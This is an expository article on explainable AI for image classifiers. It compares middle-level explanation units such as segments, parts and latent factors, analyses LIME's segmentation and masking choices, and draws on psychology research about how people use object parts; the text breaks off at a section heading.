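# Explaining image classifiers with middle-level features: segments, parts and latent factors

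## What a middle-level feature is and why it should be easier to read than pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "fox", "cat" and "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network classified a photograph as a fox. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to explain such decisions. An explanation has to refer to something in the image, and researchers can choose how large that thing is. A middle-level feature is a property of an image that is larger than a pixel, smaller than the whole object, and recognisable to a person, such as a fox's ear, the sleeve of a shirt or the length of someone's hair.

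### From a score to a relevance map

The running question in *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, University of Naples Federico II, 2020) is "Why is this a fox?" Suppose the photograph shows a fox standing in grass. The classifier receives the brightness values of the pixels as a long list of numbers and computes one number per class. A last step, the softmax, turns these into positive scores that add up to 1, which people usually treat as probabilities. "Fox" gets the highest score, so the classifier labels the photograph "fox".

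The usual way to explain the decision is a relevance map, also called a saliency map or heat map, which assigns each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's score. The two main ways to compute one are perturbation and backpropagation. Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and record how the score changes. Backpropagation methods start from the score and work backwards through the network's layers, dividing it up until every pixel has a share. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which the Naples group uses in its later work, is a backpropagation method. The map for the fox, laid over the photograph as colour, might show bright points scattered along the rim of an ear and on the muzzle, with a few in the grass.

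This kind of map is a local explanation because it concerns one input. A global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour in general, or at least how it treats a whole class, such as foxes. Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they need. Model-agnostic methods treat it as a black box, feeding it images and reading its scores, whereas model-specific methods use its internal workings.

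Two standard tests check a relevance map against the classifier. In the deletion test, the researcher removes the most relevant pixels first and watches the score for "fox" fall. If the classifier relies on those pixels, the score drops early. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, write the step as x_α = x ⊙ (1 − M_α), where x is the image, M_α is a mask with a 1 at each pixel in the most relevant fraction α, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, which turns the masked pixels black. They raise α from 10% to 90% in steps of 10% and measure the area under the resulting curve. For the fox score, a small area is good. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the most relevant pixels first, so a good map makes the score climb quickly.

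Both tests also work on larger units. In *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022) replaced whole regions of an image with random noise, starting with the most relevant region.

Deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the classifier uses. They don't measure readability, which is how easily and consistently people recognise what a feature shows. The scatter of points on the fox could score very well on a deletion test even if a reader couldn't tell what the points show.

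### Between the pixel and the prototype

Apicella, Isgrò and their co-authors define the middle-level properties of an image as its perceptually salient parts, such as the fox's tail, nose and ears. These sit between low-level features, such as single pixels, and prototypes of a whole class. A second paper from the group, *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2020), uses nearly the same wording, "perceptually salient input parts".

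A prototype here is an image that represents the class as the classifier has learned it. Researchers can produce one by activation maximisation, adjusting an image step by step to maximise the classifier's score for "fox", usually with a constraint that keeps the result looking like a photograph. The explanation consists of this image and the statement that the input resembles it.

The argument for middle-level features is that the relevance map and the prototype both leave the reader to interpret them. With the relevance map, the reader has to group some points into an ear and others into a muzzle, then decide whether the points in the grass mean anything. With the prototype, the reader has to pick out its parts, find the corresponding parts in the photograph, and guess which resemblances mattered. Apicella and colleagues say that "because it looks like this" is often too uninformative to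 be a good explanation. In either case the reader ends up thinking in terms of ears and muzzles, so the explanation might as well use those terms from the start.

In 2022 the group used the same argument against a rival approach, concept activation vectors. In this approach, a researcher collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and finds the direction inside the network that separates them from random images. The researcher then measures how sensitive a class score is to movement along that direction, which shows how much the concept matters. Apicella and colleagues object that the concept comes from outside the image being explained. A reader who learns that "stripes" counted towards "zebra" still has to find the stripes in the photograph.

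The argument is persuasive about pixels, mainly because nobody checks how the reader groups them. Two people can group the same bright points differently, one seeing an ear and the other a dark edge against a pale background, and the map doesn't show which of them is right. When a method does the grouping instead, somebody still has to choose the algorithm that cuts up the image, or the collection of pictures from which the parts come, and that choice is made independently of the classifier. If a fox classifier relied on the texture of fur over the whole body, an explanation in terms of tails and noses would be easy to read but wrong. The Naples group recognizes part of this problem and recommends learning the parts from images that overlap to some degree with the classifier's own training data.

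### Where the definition is loose

Whether a feature is "perceptually salient" depends on who is looking. Apicella and colleagues call the idea of an understandable building block imprecise and subjective, since people may differ in what they understand, and they concede that no standard criterion exists for deciding whether a block is understandable.

The lower boundary is also unclear. Many methods cut an image into superpixels, which are segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. The Naples group's papers count superpixels as middle-level features, and by size alone they are. But a superpixel may contain only a patch of evenly lit flank, which nobody would pick out as a part of a fox. Under a literal reading of the 2020 definition, that patch is too low-level. The group's own segmentation procedure produces a hierarchy of regions from coarse to fine, down to single pixels, without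 marking the level at which the regions stop being salient.

At the upper end, some of the building blocks that the 2020 method picked out for a picture of a sneaker had the outline of a whole shoe, which made them close to prototypes. By 2022 the group wrote of "middle-level or high-level" properties as if the two were interchangeable.

That 2022 paper extends the term furthest, from parts such as noses and ears to "more abstract input properties such as shape, viewpoint, thickness". Viewpoint is not a piece of an image, so to cover both sorts of property, Apicella and colleagues define features using an auto-encoder. This is a pair of functions in which the encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers h = (h₁, …, h_m) and the decoder turns the list back into an image. Each number is one feature. The definition is very broad, because any list of numbers that a decoder can turn back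 into an image supplies candidate features, whether or not a person could recognise what each number stands for. Apicella and colleagues hypothesise that some auto-encoders extract properties that people find salient. The mathematics does not guarantee that people will recognise a feature, so this has to be established for each one.

### Segments, parts and latent factors

Under the common name are three different things.

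A segment is a connected region of one image, and every pixel belongs to exactly one segment. If v_i is the image x with everything outside segment i set to zero, then x = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_m. In one example from 2022, a classifier labelled a photograph of a dog in a wig "poodle", although the dog was plainly of another breed. The most relevant segments highlighted the wig.

A part is a visual component that can be recognised in other images. The 2020 paper obtains its parts by sparse dictionary learning, which finds a set of building blocks and approximates each image in a collection by adding a few of them together. For a small clothing classifier, the building blocks included sleeves. Long sleeves appeared in the explanation for a picture classified as a jumper, and short sleeves in the explanation for one classified as a t-shirt.

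A latent factor is one of the numbers a generative model uses to represent an image, and changing it changes some property of the generated image. Apicella and colleagues trained such a model to describe each portrait with ten numbers, then asked which mattered most to a classifier that sorted the portraits into male and female. When they varied the two most relevant numbers and decoded the results into images, the hair appeared to change in length and style.

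| | Segment | Part | Latent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to a place in the image | Yes, to a fixed set of pixels | Usually, though the place can differ between images | Often not; one number can alter the whole picture |
| Comparable across images | No, each image has its own segments | Yes | Yes, the same coordinate exists for every image |
| Easy to name | Only if its outline follows that of a thing | Often | Only after someone has watched what changes |

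A reader with more than one image needs explanations that can be compared. The Naples group criticizes LIME, a widely used method that explains a decision by scoring superpixels, for not providing them. Two photographs of foxes yield two unrelated sets of superpixels, so the reader can't tell from the scores alone whether the classifier relied on the same thing both times. The reader can look at both results and see an ear in each, but is then doing the interpretation again.

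Methods of all three kinds also differ in where their features come from. Some find features independently of the classifier, using a segmentation algorithm or a generative model, while others derive them from the classifier's internal activity. Apicella and colleagues favour independence and warn of a short circuit, in which the concepts used to explain a classifier are too closely bound up with that classifier. This is not obviously a defect, because features derived from the classifier are more likely to match what it uses, though independent features are more likely to match what people see. The choice is a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, and the warning about short circuits covers only one side of it.

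### Reasons from psychology

The best-known evidence for expecting people to do better with an ear than with a cloud of points concerns how people describe things. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) showed that in a series such as furniture, table, card table, people prefer to name things at one level, called the basic level, which here is "table". They can list many more attributes for a table than for furniture, but very few more for a card table than for a table.

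Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, asked what those extra attributes were. They reanalysed the lists from the 1976 work, in which people had 90 seconds to write down a category's attributes. The earlier researchers dropped any attribute that fewer than a third of the participants mentioned, and seven judges then corrected the lists for consistency. Tversky and Hemenway sorted the attributes into parts, such as "legs", and everything else, such as "you eat on it". Parts made up 20% of the attributes for general categories like furniture, 64% at the basic level and 60% for specific categories like card table. For plants and animals, the figures at the same three levels were 40%, 52% and 38%. People also thought of parts early at the basic level, where 71% of the parts were in the first half of a person's list.

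Tversky and Hemenway suggest that parts have this status because their names describe both appearance and function. "Handle" refers to something long and thin that fits the hand, and also to something for grasping. "Red" and "heavy" don't have this double meaning. The reader of an explanation that mentions a handle therefore learns from one word what the part looks like and what it is for.

People also agree, up to a point, on which parts are good ones. Fifteen participants rated the parts of everyday objects on a seven-point scale, and the seat came out as the best part of a chair and the blade as the best part of a saw. Intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.21 for trucks to 0.66 for saws and lettuce, so it would be fairer to call the agreement moderate and dependent on the object than to call it good, as the study does.

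Tversky and Hemenway also found that parts separate basic-level categories from one another but mostly fail to separate the specific categories underneath. Of ten familiar kinds of bird, the typical part belonged to all ten, while the typical attribute of any other sort belonged to only two. (Trees were an exception, with no difference between parts and other attributes.) People added a modifier, as in "white petals", to 34% of the parts they mentioned for specific categories, against 10% at the basic level. Image classifiers are often asked to make these fine distinctions, such as telling a husky from a shih-tzu, which has the same parts. The results are therefore a reason to expect that "ears, muzzle, legs" will read well as an explanation of "dog" but explain almost nothing about "husky".

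Murphy (1991) raised a more basic doubt about whether parts give basic-level categories their privileged place. These categories may be privileged because they are both informative and distinct from their neighbours, a combination that parts merely tend to accompany in real objects. If Murphy is right, any informative and distinctive property should help a reader as much as a part does, including a latent factor for colour or thickness.

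The second line of evidence concerns recognition. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) proposes that the visual system cuts an object's outline at its deep concavities, where one convex piece meets another, and then matches each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, cones and wedges. In this theory, an object is an arrangement of geons, so moving a curved handle from the side of a cylinder to the top changes a cup into a pail.

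On this account, very few geons should be enough to identify an object. There are 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs of geons, and Biederman counts 57.6 ways of joining each pair, based on their relative size, whether one is above or beside the other, and where they meet. (The number is fractional because the vertical relation applies to only about 80% of objects.) That makes about 74,600 possible two-geon objects, and a third geon raises the number to about 154 million. Biederman liberally estimates that a person knows 30,000 types of object. If real objects are spread fairly evenly over the possible arrangements, two or three geons in the right arrangement will nearly always identify an object.

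Biederman, Ju and Clapper tested the prediction with line drawings of 36 common objects, which needed up to nine components to look complete. Forty-eight people saw each drawing for a tenth of a second and named the object. When a drawing showed only three or four components of an object that needed six or nine, they were right almost 90% of the time. For example, they could recognize an airplane from just its fuselage and wings.

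This gives only limited support to explanations that list a few parts. The experimenters showed the largest components first, but moved small ones forward if they were especially informative, so the result is weak evidence about an arbitrary handful of parts. Biederman states that none of the experiments tests the particular set of 36 geons. The theory covers objects with definite boundaries, but not things like sand and water, which people probably recognise by colour and texture. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all theories of this type also assume that the relations between parts and whole can be detected in every view from which a person would recognise the object. That assumption is doubtful for a fox asleep with its nose under its tail.

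Biederman gives colour and texture only a secondary role in human recognition, but a classifier can use any regularity that helped it in training. The more its way of recognising objects differs from that of people, the less accurately the parts people use will describe what it does.

The third reason comes from how people explain things in general. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to one another. Two of the main findings bear directly on the choice of unit. First, people pick one or two causes from a possibly endless list and treat these as the explanation. Second, people explain by contrast, so the question "why did P happen?" nearly always includes an unspoken "instead of Q". *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same research, adds a point from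 the philosopher Peter Lipton: a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the answer needs only the difference between two cases and not the full causes of either.

Middle-level features suit both habits, selection and contrast. A relevance map of a 224 by 224 photograph assigns a number to every one of its 50,176 pixels without selecting any, whereas a list of three parts is already a selection. Contrast is also easier to express in parts. In the clothing example, the picture is a t-shirt and not a jumper because the sleeves are short. However, according to Miller's survey, cognitive biases influence which causes people select, so a short explanation can satisfy its reader and still omit what mattered most.

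Miller also complains that most work in explainable AI relies on researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. The early work on middle-level features is open to the same complaint. In 2020 the Naples group judged by inspection whether its building blocks were understandable, and in 2022 it judged the relevance of its segments by "qualitative visual inspection" and a deletion test. The psychological experiments did not test such explanations. Tversky and Hemenway's participants worked from category names, and Biederman's looked at clean line drawings of whole components. None of them had to say what a highlighted region of a photograph showed or predict what a classifier would do next. These results give reason to expect middle-level features to be readable, but only user studies of the explanations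 themselves can test that.

### The questions that users bring

If explanations are contrastive, the quality of an explanation depends on the question it answers, and relevance maps are usually presented without a question. Elisha and colleagues try to fix this with a taxonomy that has two axes, reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise (why this class?) or contrastive (why this class and not that one?). The granularity is either fine, for a single class such as "husky", or coarse, for a group such as "dog".

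| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Contrastive | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

Mixed questions are also possible, such as why a picture shows a sports car and not some other kind of car. The paper argues that one map cannot answer all of these questions. Highlighted fur texture may be a good answer to the question about the shih-tzu, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

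The technical change is small, because most methods for making relevance maps explain a single number, the score f_A of class A, and work equally well on other numbers computed from the scores. One can explain the difference f_A − f_B to ask why A and not B, the sum of the members' scores to ask about a group of classes, or the difference between two such sums to compare groups. Elisha and colleagues took their groups from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and required at least five classes in each.

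They also devised a version of the deletion test for each type of question, and found that with almost every method, explanations scored higher on questions about groups than on questions about single classes. Grad-CAM, a popular relevance method, scored 42.6 on questions like "why car?" and 4.5 on questions like "why sports car and not other cars?" when tested with a standard network and the ImageNet photographs. They conclude that groups are easier to explain. That may well be true, but the gap between 42.6 and 4.5 is weak evidence for it because the scores come from different formulas. They base their claim that users rarely want only "why this class?" on examples and on Miller's survey, and did not ask any users.

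Although the taxonomy was made for maps of pixels, its questions apply to explanations in any unit, and its granularity axis is related to what Tversky and Hemenway found about parts. A list of parts can answer a basic-level question such as "Why dog?" "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" is about more specific categories, and Elisha and colleagues suggest that the answer lies in the pattern of the fur or the blue of the eyes, which are a texture and a qualified part. A segment drawn around the eye would show a reader where to look, but not that the colour was what mattered.

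## Cutting one image into segments

Segments are the easiest middle-level features to obtain because an algorithm can cut them out of a single photograph, without other images or a trained generative model. Most segment-based explanations come from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME hides random sets of segments, records the classifier's scores, and fits a simple model to the results.

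### Hiding segments and fitting a surrogate

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the image version with its default settings. For the photograph of the fox, it works like this:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into d segments, typically a few dozen.
2. LIME draws a random mask z = (z₁, …, z_d), in which each entry is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Where z_j is 1, segment j stays as it is. Where z_j is 0, LIME paints it over with a plain colour.
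3. The classifier scores the masked photograph for "fox". LIME repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 1,000 scores.
4. LIME fits a linear surrogate model, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, to those scores.
5. LIME highlights the segments with the largest positive coefficients, usually five of them.

The fit in step 4 looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σᵢ π(zᵢ) · [f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ)]² + Ω(g)

Here xᵢ is the photograph with mask zᵢ applied, and f(xᵢ) is the classifier's score for it. The weight π(zᵢ) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the masked photograph and the original grows, so errors matter most when few segments are hidden. The constant σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The 2016 version ruled out any surrogate that used more than K segments, whereas the current default only discourages large coefficients.

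Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a picture of a dog playing a guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, and the segments for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

In their best-known demonstration, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's segments for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No control group looked at the pictures twice without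 explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Snow is also an easy case for segments, because it fills whole regions of the picture.

### A head cut in two

The surrogate adds up one contribution per segment, but many classifiers aren't additive. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if the fox's whole head is visible and 0 otherwise. Suppose we then cut the head into left and right halves and fit an unweighted linear surrogate to all four masks.

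| Left half | Right half | Classifier's score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 1 | 0.75 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0 | −0.25 |

The best fit is g(z) = −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. Each half gets a coefficient of 0.5, although neither half alone raises the classifier's score. The surrogate is off by 0.25 on each of the four masks, so its squared errors add up to 0.25. The scores' squared deviations from their mean add up to 0.75, so R², the share of the variation that the surrogate reproduces, is 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 0.67. If the algorithm had kept the head whole, there would be two masks with scores 1 and 0, and g(z) = z would fit them exactly.

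Garreau and Mardaoui prove a general version. If a classifier detects a shape only when all of it is visible, and the segmentation spreads the shape over p segments, each of those segments gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. The same calculation gives an R² of p/(2^p − 1) for the unweighted fit, so a head split into four segments yields coefficients of 0.125 and an R² of 0.27. LIME's default weighting gives almost no weight to the mask that hides everything, which changes these numbers when there are only two segments. But when Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a handwritten digit, the coefficients were close to 1/2^(p−1).

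Splitting a segment can also change which segment ranks first. Suppose a whole head adds 0.8 to the classifier's score and a patch of grass adds 0.2. If the head is split into four pieces that score 0.1 each, the grass ranks first, and a reader would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on grass.

### Where the boundaries come from

Superpixel algorithms cut an image according to the colour and position of its pixels. SLIC treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It starts with a set of centres, assigns every pixel to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats until nothing changes. The user sets the approximate number of segments and how much weight position gets relative to colour. More weight on position gives more compact, regular segments.

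Quickshift, LIME's default, uses the same five coordinates but finds regions where the points are dense. It links each pixel to a nearby pixel in a denser neighbourhood, and all the pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form one segment. The user can set the size of the neighbourhood and the longest link allowed, but can't set the number of segments directly.

Neither algorithm identifies objects or their parts, so if the fox's ear is the same brown as the branch behind it, the ear and branch may end up in one segment. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's superpixels become unusable when something partly covers the object or when the image is noisy, and lets the user draw the segments by hand. Hand-drawn segments are recognisable, but the explanation can then score only the regions that the user thought to outline.

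A hierarchical segmentation provides segments of many sizes instead of one. *H-SPAM* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2026) defines it as one in which every boundary at a coarse level is also a boundary at each finer level. A coarse segment is therefore a union of whole finer ones, so a reader can split "head" into ears and muzzle without any piece crossing the edge of the head. *H-SPAM* starts from small superpixels and repeatedly merges the two most similar neighbours, at first only within the outline of a single object. It builds 1,250 levels for a 481 by 321 image in 0.44 seconds. Nesting loses some accuracy, since a bad merge at a fine level stays in every coarser one.

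The guarantee applies only to the segments' boundaries, not to their scores. In the example above, the whole head has a coefficient of 1, but the coefficients of its four quarters add up to 0.5.

### Outlines from Segment Anything

Segment Anything, a neural network that Meta released in 2023, outlines objects much as a person would. Given a grid of points on a photograph, it returns masks for whatever it finds at each point, often both a whole object and its parts. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) use these masks as the segments in LIME and call the method DSEG-LIME. It discards masks smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, where a car door, for example, goes under the car. It then assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest segment and runs LIME on the top level of the tree. The user can request a second round, which splits the highest-scoring segments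 into their parts and scores those.

They compared this with four older segmentation algorithms on 100 images, using the EfficientNetB4 classifier. They adjusted the older algorithms to produce a similar number of segments, about 21 per image. They also asked 87 people to rate explanations for 20 of the images on a scale from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective). The table shows the results with ordinary LIME.

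| Source of segments | Decision changes when the highlighted segments are removed (of 100) | Decision survives on the highlighted segments alone (of 100) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |

People clearly preferred the Segment Anything outlines, giving them the top rating in 1,042 of 1,740 comparisons. But they were asked which picture best explained a label such as "airplane", which didn't require them to work out anything about the classifier. A cleanly cut-out airplane is an attractive answer whether or not the classifier used all of it.

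The large gap in the first column has a similar explanation. At the top level of the tree, a segment is often the entire object, as with the airliner and the gorilla in the paper's illustrations. Removing the whole airliner will usually change the decision "airliner". That segment is too big to be a middle-level feature by the definition used here, and highlighting it does very little to explain the decision. The second round is a more relevant test because its segments are pieces of objects. In that round, the decision changed for 45 images (39 with SLIC) and stayed the same for 63 (74 with SLIC), so most of the advantage disappeared. The second round does give more informative explanations in some cases. For a cross between a horse and a zebra that the classifier labelled "zebra", the first round highlighted the whole animal and the second highlighted the striped areas.

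Segment Anything can also fail to divide an image at all. Knab and colleagues show that it returned an image of a hermit crab on sand as one segment, while SLIC at least produced segments that could be scored.

Explain Any Concept (Sun et al., 2023) also starts from Segment Anything masks but scores them differently. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023), the method fits a lightweight surrogate, a "per-input equivalent", to stand in for the classifier on one image, then queries the surrogate to score the segments. The scores are Shapley values, which divide the classifier's output among the segments according to a set of fairness rules. Unlike LIME, the method doesn't work with every model, because it uses the classifier's internal representations.

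Knab and colleagues compared it with DSEG-LIME on 50 images, using a ResNet classifier. Removing the segments it highlighted changed the decision for 38 images, compared with 27 for DSEG-LIME, and those segments alone were enough to preserve the decision for 35, compared with 20. Its explanations were less than half the size, but it took about 40 times as long, and the people in the rating study did not see its explanations. The survey also warns that, with any method built on general-purpose outlines, the segments of a medical scan may not match anything a doctor would recognise.

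### What to paint over a hidden segment

A classifier needs a complete image, so "hiding" a segment means painting over it. The 2016 paper used grey, but LIME's current default is the segment's own mean colour, which the DSEG-LIME experiments also used. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) shows that mean colours can fail to hide what is in the image. The classifier gave a photograph of a husky a probability of 83% for "Eskimo dog". Painting every segment except one in its mean colour only lowered the probability to 77%, whereas painting the same segments black lowered it to 9%. The mean colours had turned the photograph into a coarse mosaic in which the dog was still recognisable.

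To check that this was not due to chance, Sokol and Flach took 100 ImageNet photographs, cut each into 5 to 40 SLIC segments, and hid growing numbers of segments in eight ways: with six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and the segment's own mean colour. The fixed and random colours all disturbed the classifier by about the same amount. The mean colour disturbed it less, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller, because small segments are already nearly uniform. They advise against mean-colour masking altogether.

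Garreau and Mardaoui analyze LIME on a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weight λ_u for pixel u. They show that LIME's coefficient for a segment is the sum of λ_u(x_u − x̄_u) over the segment's pixels, where x_u is the original value and x̄_u is the value that replaces it. If the weights are equal across the segment and x̄_u is the segment's mean, the differences cancel and the coefficient is zero, even if the classifier's score depends entirely on how red the segment is.

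Fixed colours can still affect the prediction, since a classifier may associate black or white with particular classes. They also leave the outline of the hidden segment visible. This matters more when segments follow real objects closely, because a black patch in the exact shape of a fox's head still shows the shape of the head. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes LIME-G, a variant of LIME in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible content. The masked photographs then look more natural, but the explanation depends on the content that a second neural network generates.

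### How much the choice of segments matters

With so many settings, it is hard to know which ones affect the results most. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared a 7 by 7 grid with 49 SLIC segments, so the number of segments was nearly the same. They also tried five attribution methods, which turn the recorded scores into a relevance for each segment, including LIME's linear fit.

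They measure quality by hiding the least relevant pixels first in one run and the most relevant first in another, then taking the difference between the average scores. Higher is better. With LIME's linear fit, moving from the grid to SLIC raised the result from 15.0% to 17.4%. In both cases the paint faded out towards the edge of each hidden segment, and every pixel in a segment received the same relevance. Smoothing the relevance too, by giving each pixel a blend of the surrounding segments' scores, raised the grid to 16.8% and SLIC to 18.2%. With SLIC and a single relevance per segment, four of the five attribution methods scored between 17.1% and 18.0%. The fifth scored lower, but the researchers had tested it only with the simplest ways of choosing masks. So when choosing between LIME and its close relatives, the segmentation deserves more attention than the formula.

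Despite the paper's title, the choice of masks had an even larger effect. LIME's fit scored 6.8% with 50 random masks, 24.1% with 400, and 25.8% with several thousand. The low score with 50 masks is unsurprising, because they barely determine the fit's 50 unknowns (49 segments and an intercept). Smoothing the relevance also turns a few crisp segments back into the kind of blurred heat map they were supposed to replace, a drawback the measure doesn't capture.

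Superpixels beat the grid in that comparison, but Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for scanned documents in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into 16 types, such as letters and invoices, and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms. They painted hidden segments black and compared Quickshift and SLIC with segments designed for documents: the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, a plain 4 by 4 grid, and combinations in which a grid divides the space between the text boxes.

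| Segments | Consistency | Fit (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest in one piece | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, 4 by 4 grid between | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
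| Text boxes, 10 by 10 grid between | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, 30 by 10 grid between | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Consistency is the average rank correlation between explanations from repeated runs on the same page with different random masks. A value of 1 means the ranking of segments never changes. Higher values are better in every column except deletion.

The plain grid was the most consistent, although it cuts straight through words and tables. It has only 16 coefficients to estimate, and each cell covers a sixteenth of the page, so hiding one usually makes a noticeable difference. With hundreds of small segments, most coefficients are close to zero, and their order depends on chance. Consistency is therefore easy to obtain with a few large segments. If a page is split into only a top and a bottom half, the ranking will hardly ever change, but the reader will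 learn almost nothing.

Telnoff and colleagues recognise that consistency falls as the number of segments rises. In their combinations, the text boxes stay the same while the grid between them gets finer, and consistency drops from 0.875 to 0.615. Yet they attribute much of the superpixels' poor results to segments that don't follow the layout of the page. The table gives reason to doubt this for SLIC, whose results are close to those for text boxes with a 10 by 10 grid on all four measures, even though the latter keeps every text box intact. Since they didn't run SLIC with 16 segments, or match the counts in any other way, the comparison can't separate the effect of the segments' shape from that of their number. Garreau and Mardaoui's theory also suggests that the number matters. In their proof, the number of masks that guarantees a stable explanation grows with the seventh power of the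 number of segments, so doubling the segments multiplies it by 128. This worst-case bound is far too pessimistic in practice, but more segments do require more masks.

The number of segments doesn't explain everything. Text boxes alone and text boxes with the rest of the page in one piece differ by a single segment, yet insertion falls from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion gets more than ten times worse. The likely culprit is the paint, since turning the whole background of a white page black produces an image unlike anything in the training data. This row also has the best fit in the table, so a high R² is no assurance that the ranking of segments is right. And Quickshift's low deletion score, which looks good by itself, comes with an insertion score near zero. The classifier seems to lose confidence wherever the black patches fall. (Deletion tests have other weaknesses, which apply to features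 of any kind.)

The strongest argument for text boxes comes from a known flaw in the document collection. Many pages carry an identification code that reveals their type, and earlier research found that classifiers rely on such codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, the code was the most relevant segment on 15 of them. SLIC ranked the code among its top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. Someone reading the SLIC explanations would almost certainly have missed the shortcut.

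SLIC can obscure a code by merging it with the blank paper around it or by spreading it over several segments. In the second case, each segment gets only a fraction of the credit, as with the split head. The count somewhat favors the text boxes, because the researchers selected the 15 pages by what the text boxes had found and didn't look for codes that only SLIC had found. Still, a 4 by 4 grid would have been no better at identifying the code. It could have flagged a corner of the page very consistently without showing that the code was the reason.

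### What segments cannot express

Better boundaries don't help when the classifier relies on something that isn't a region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding any one segment leaves the rest of the picture sepia, and no set of segments corresponds to the tone. Similarly, painting over the husky's blue eye removes the colour along with the rest of the eye. To isolate the colour, one would have to change only that.

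Shape and pose are harder still, because they depend on how regions fit together. A curled-up fox and a standing fox may have the same head, legs and tail in different places. LIME's masks show or hide those segments but never move them, and its surrogate has no term for their arrangement.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already faced the problem the Naples group complains about, that segments can't be compared across images, when they extended LIME from explaining single decisions to explaining whole models. With text, they could add up a word's importance over many documents. They suggested matching segments of photographs by features such as colour histograms, but left this for later work.

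Newer segmentation models partly solve this problem. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object in an image or video. If a user asked for "fox ear" in a thousand photographs and the model found the ears reliably, LIME could score the same named segment in each one. However, the user would have to know in advance which words to try, and would be unlikely to think of something like an identification code in the corner of an invoice.

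## Learning a vocabulary of parts shared by many images

SAM 3 can find the same part in many photographs, but only if the user names it first. Another approach is to discover recurring parts by analysing many images together, without changing the trained classifier. This usually produces a dictionary of building blocks called atoms, which may be pictures learned from pixels or patterns of activity learned from inside the classifier. Some researchers instead train classifiers to decide by parts from the start.

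### Dictionaries of pixels

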